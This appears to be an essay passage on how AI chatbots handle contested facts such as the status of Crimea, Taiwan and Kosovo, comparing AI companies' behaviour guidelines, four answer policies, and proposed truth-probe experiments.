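OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) instructed its models to follow the evidence on factual questions and, on most moral questions, to present the context without taking a stance. Where views differ, a model should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". OpenAI also warned against "false neutrality" when there is no valid opposing view.

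Contested institutional facts fall between these types. Acceptance is part of what makes an institutional fact true, so answering "in proportion to acceptance" is reasonable for questions about statehood. But to apply this advice to Crimea, somebody must first decide whether to count acceptance by states, by people in general or by residents of the peninsula.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values around which the company reorganised the Spec in October 2026, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively,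 and shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

The new version also has more guidance on using context, such as earlier conversations. Context could help the model work out which layer of a contested fact a user needs. Someone planning a trip to Taipei needs to know who issues the visas, and a law student may need the theories of recognition. The model would do harm if it used a person's language or nationality to decide what to say about the same layer.

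Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The 2025 version had the same weakness here. It used whether tall people should be allowed to play sports as one example of a question that needs no balancing, which doesn't help a model decide how to answer a disputed question like whether Kosovo is a state.

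False premises are easier to handle. The question "When did the People's Republic lose control of Taiwan?" presupposes that it once had control, and a model can correct that premise without taking a view on who ought to govern the island. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an update in August clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks for balanced information on genuinely contested questions and for neutral wording, but rules out false balance where the evidence is clear. The company's test of even-handedness, from November 2025, checks whether a model helps equally well with matching requests from opposite political sides. The test centres on American politics. Applied to Taiwan, it would show whether a model writes equally good essays for and against statehood, but not whether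 it correctly reports who governs the island.

### Four policies and their costs

**Reporting every side** suits disputes about values and lets users see who holds which view. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) defines success as having as many people as possible on each side say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage on both sides. If 80% of one side and 50% of the other approve of one answer, while 65% of each approve of another, the definition favours the second. Because it compares percentages, China's 1.4 billion people wouldn't outvote Taiwan's 23 million.

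Balance can hide a settled brute fact, so reporting every side works only after the answer has stated the brute facts. Maduro's supporters might have rated an answer fairer if it left out the tally sheets. Stray's standard requires only that an answer include each side's perspective, so an answer could mention the sheets and still explain the government's position. But if people rate an answer lower for including true and relevant evidence, equal approval conflicts with honesty, and honesty should take priority.

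One policy is to follow the majority of states, which gives every user the same answer and lets anyone check it. In March 2014 the UN General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions, so the policy places Crimea in Ukraine. But under this policy Taiwan is not a state, which doesn't help an exporter who needs to know whose customs officers will open a container. States can also disagree about what the majority recognises. Kosovo's government counts recognitions from more than half of the UN's 193 members, while Serbian officials have put the number below half because they treat some recognitions as withdrawn. The policy is sound for reporting what states recognise, but it can't answer questions about control.

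One policy is to follow the law of the user's jurisdiction. People have to live under the law that local officials enforce, and a chatbot that ignored it could get them into trouble. But this policy would produce the pattern that BorderLines found, with users in Moscow and Kyiv receiving opposite answers to the same question. It would also let governments dictate answers by passing laws. Publicly calling for Crimea's return to Ukraine is a crime in Russia, but that doesn't justify telling Russians that nobody disputes Crimea's status. Even practical advice may need to cover more than one jurisdiction. Someone buying a flat in Sevastopol needs to know that Russian officials control the local land register and that Ukraine doesn't accept their authority over it.

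**A chatbot can state a standard and apply it.** "By the Montevideo conditions, Taiwan has a strong case for statehood" can be true whichever theory of recognition the reader prefers. A critic can reply that choosing Montevideo already favours Taipei, just as choosing UN membership favours Beijing. That criticism is fair when an answer gives one standard and omits that another would change the result, but mentioning both takes only one more clause. This policy also keeps the good parts of the others, since a chatbot can still report the majority's position or local law, labelled as such.

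A version of the same objection applies to names, because every available name may please one side. Ko writes "Republic of China (Taiwan)", following Taipei's foreign ministry. The International Organization for Standardization, which sets the country codes that websites use in drop-down menus, lists "Taiwan, Province of China". Any choice signals something, but using a name to pick out a place doesn't assert what the name implies. Someone who says the Gulf of Mexico is warm hasn't claimed that Mexico owns it. A chatbot can use the name the reader will recognise and add the other where the dispute matters. That won't satisfy people who think using the wrong name is itself an offence, but it shouldn't leave anyone with a false belief.

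If a user asks "Is Taiwan a country, yes or no?" and wants the answer to cover both theories of recognition, one word is not enough. If the user is filling in a delivery address, "yes" is accurate enough. If no purpose is apparent, adding a short condition is more honest than keeping to the one-word format.

### What a truth probe might read

Li and colleagues, Guey and colleagues, and Ko all scored written answers, so their results don't show whether a model's truth readings also change with the language. A researcher could run a probe on three statements in both Russian and Ukrainian: "Russia controls Crimea", "Most states regard Crimea as part of Ukraine" and "Crimea is part of Russia". The first two should get high readings in both languages. If only the reading for "Crimea is part of Russia" changed, the language would probably be affecting which standard the model applies. If all three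 changed, the probe might just work worse in one language, so the researcher would have to check undisputed statements such as "Spain controls Madrid".

The truth labels in datasets also need care. Marks and Tegmark label "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" as true, which follows the position of most states. If a probe gives that sentence a low score, the model may be tracking who controls the city rather than making an error about it. A probe with a third category for "neither true nor false" might put the sentence there, but it should classify the sentence as true or false once the wording specifies a standard.

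Using an invented country would avoid the problem of what the model has already learned about real ones. Suppose Velmora splits, and two parliaments each claim authority over the whole country. The northern parliament keeps the five-mark coin, the southern one withdraws it, and courts in each half follow their own parliament. "Under the northern parliament's law, the coin is legal tender" should get a high reading, and the same sentence about the southern parliament a low one. "The coin is legal tender throughout Velmora" has no agreed answer, so a confident reading either way would suggest that the model represents one parliament's law as the law of the whole country. "The coin consists of nickel" should get a high reading whichever parliament's law is specified.
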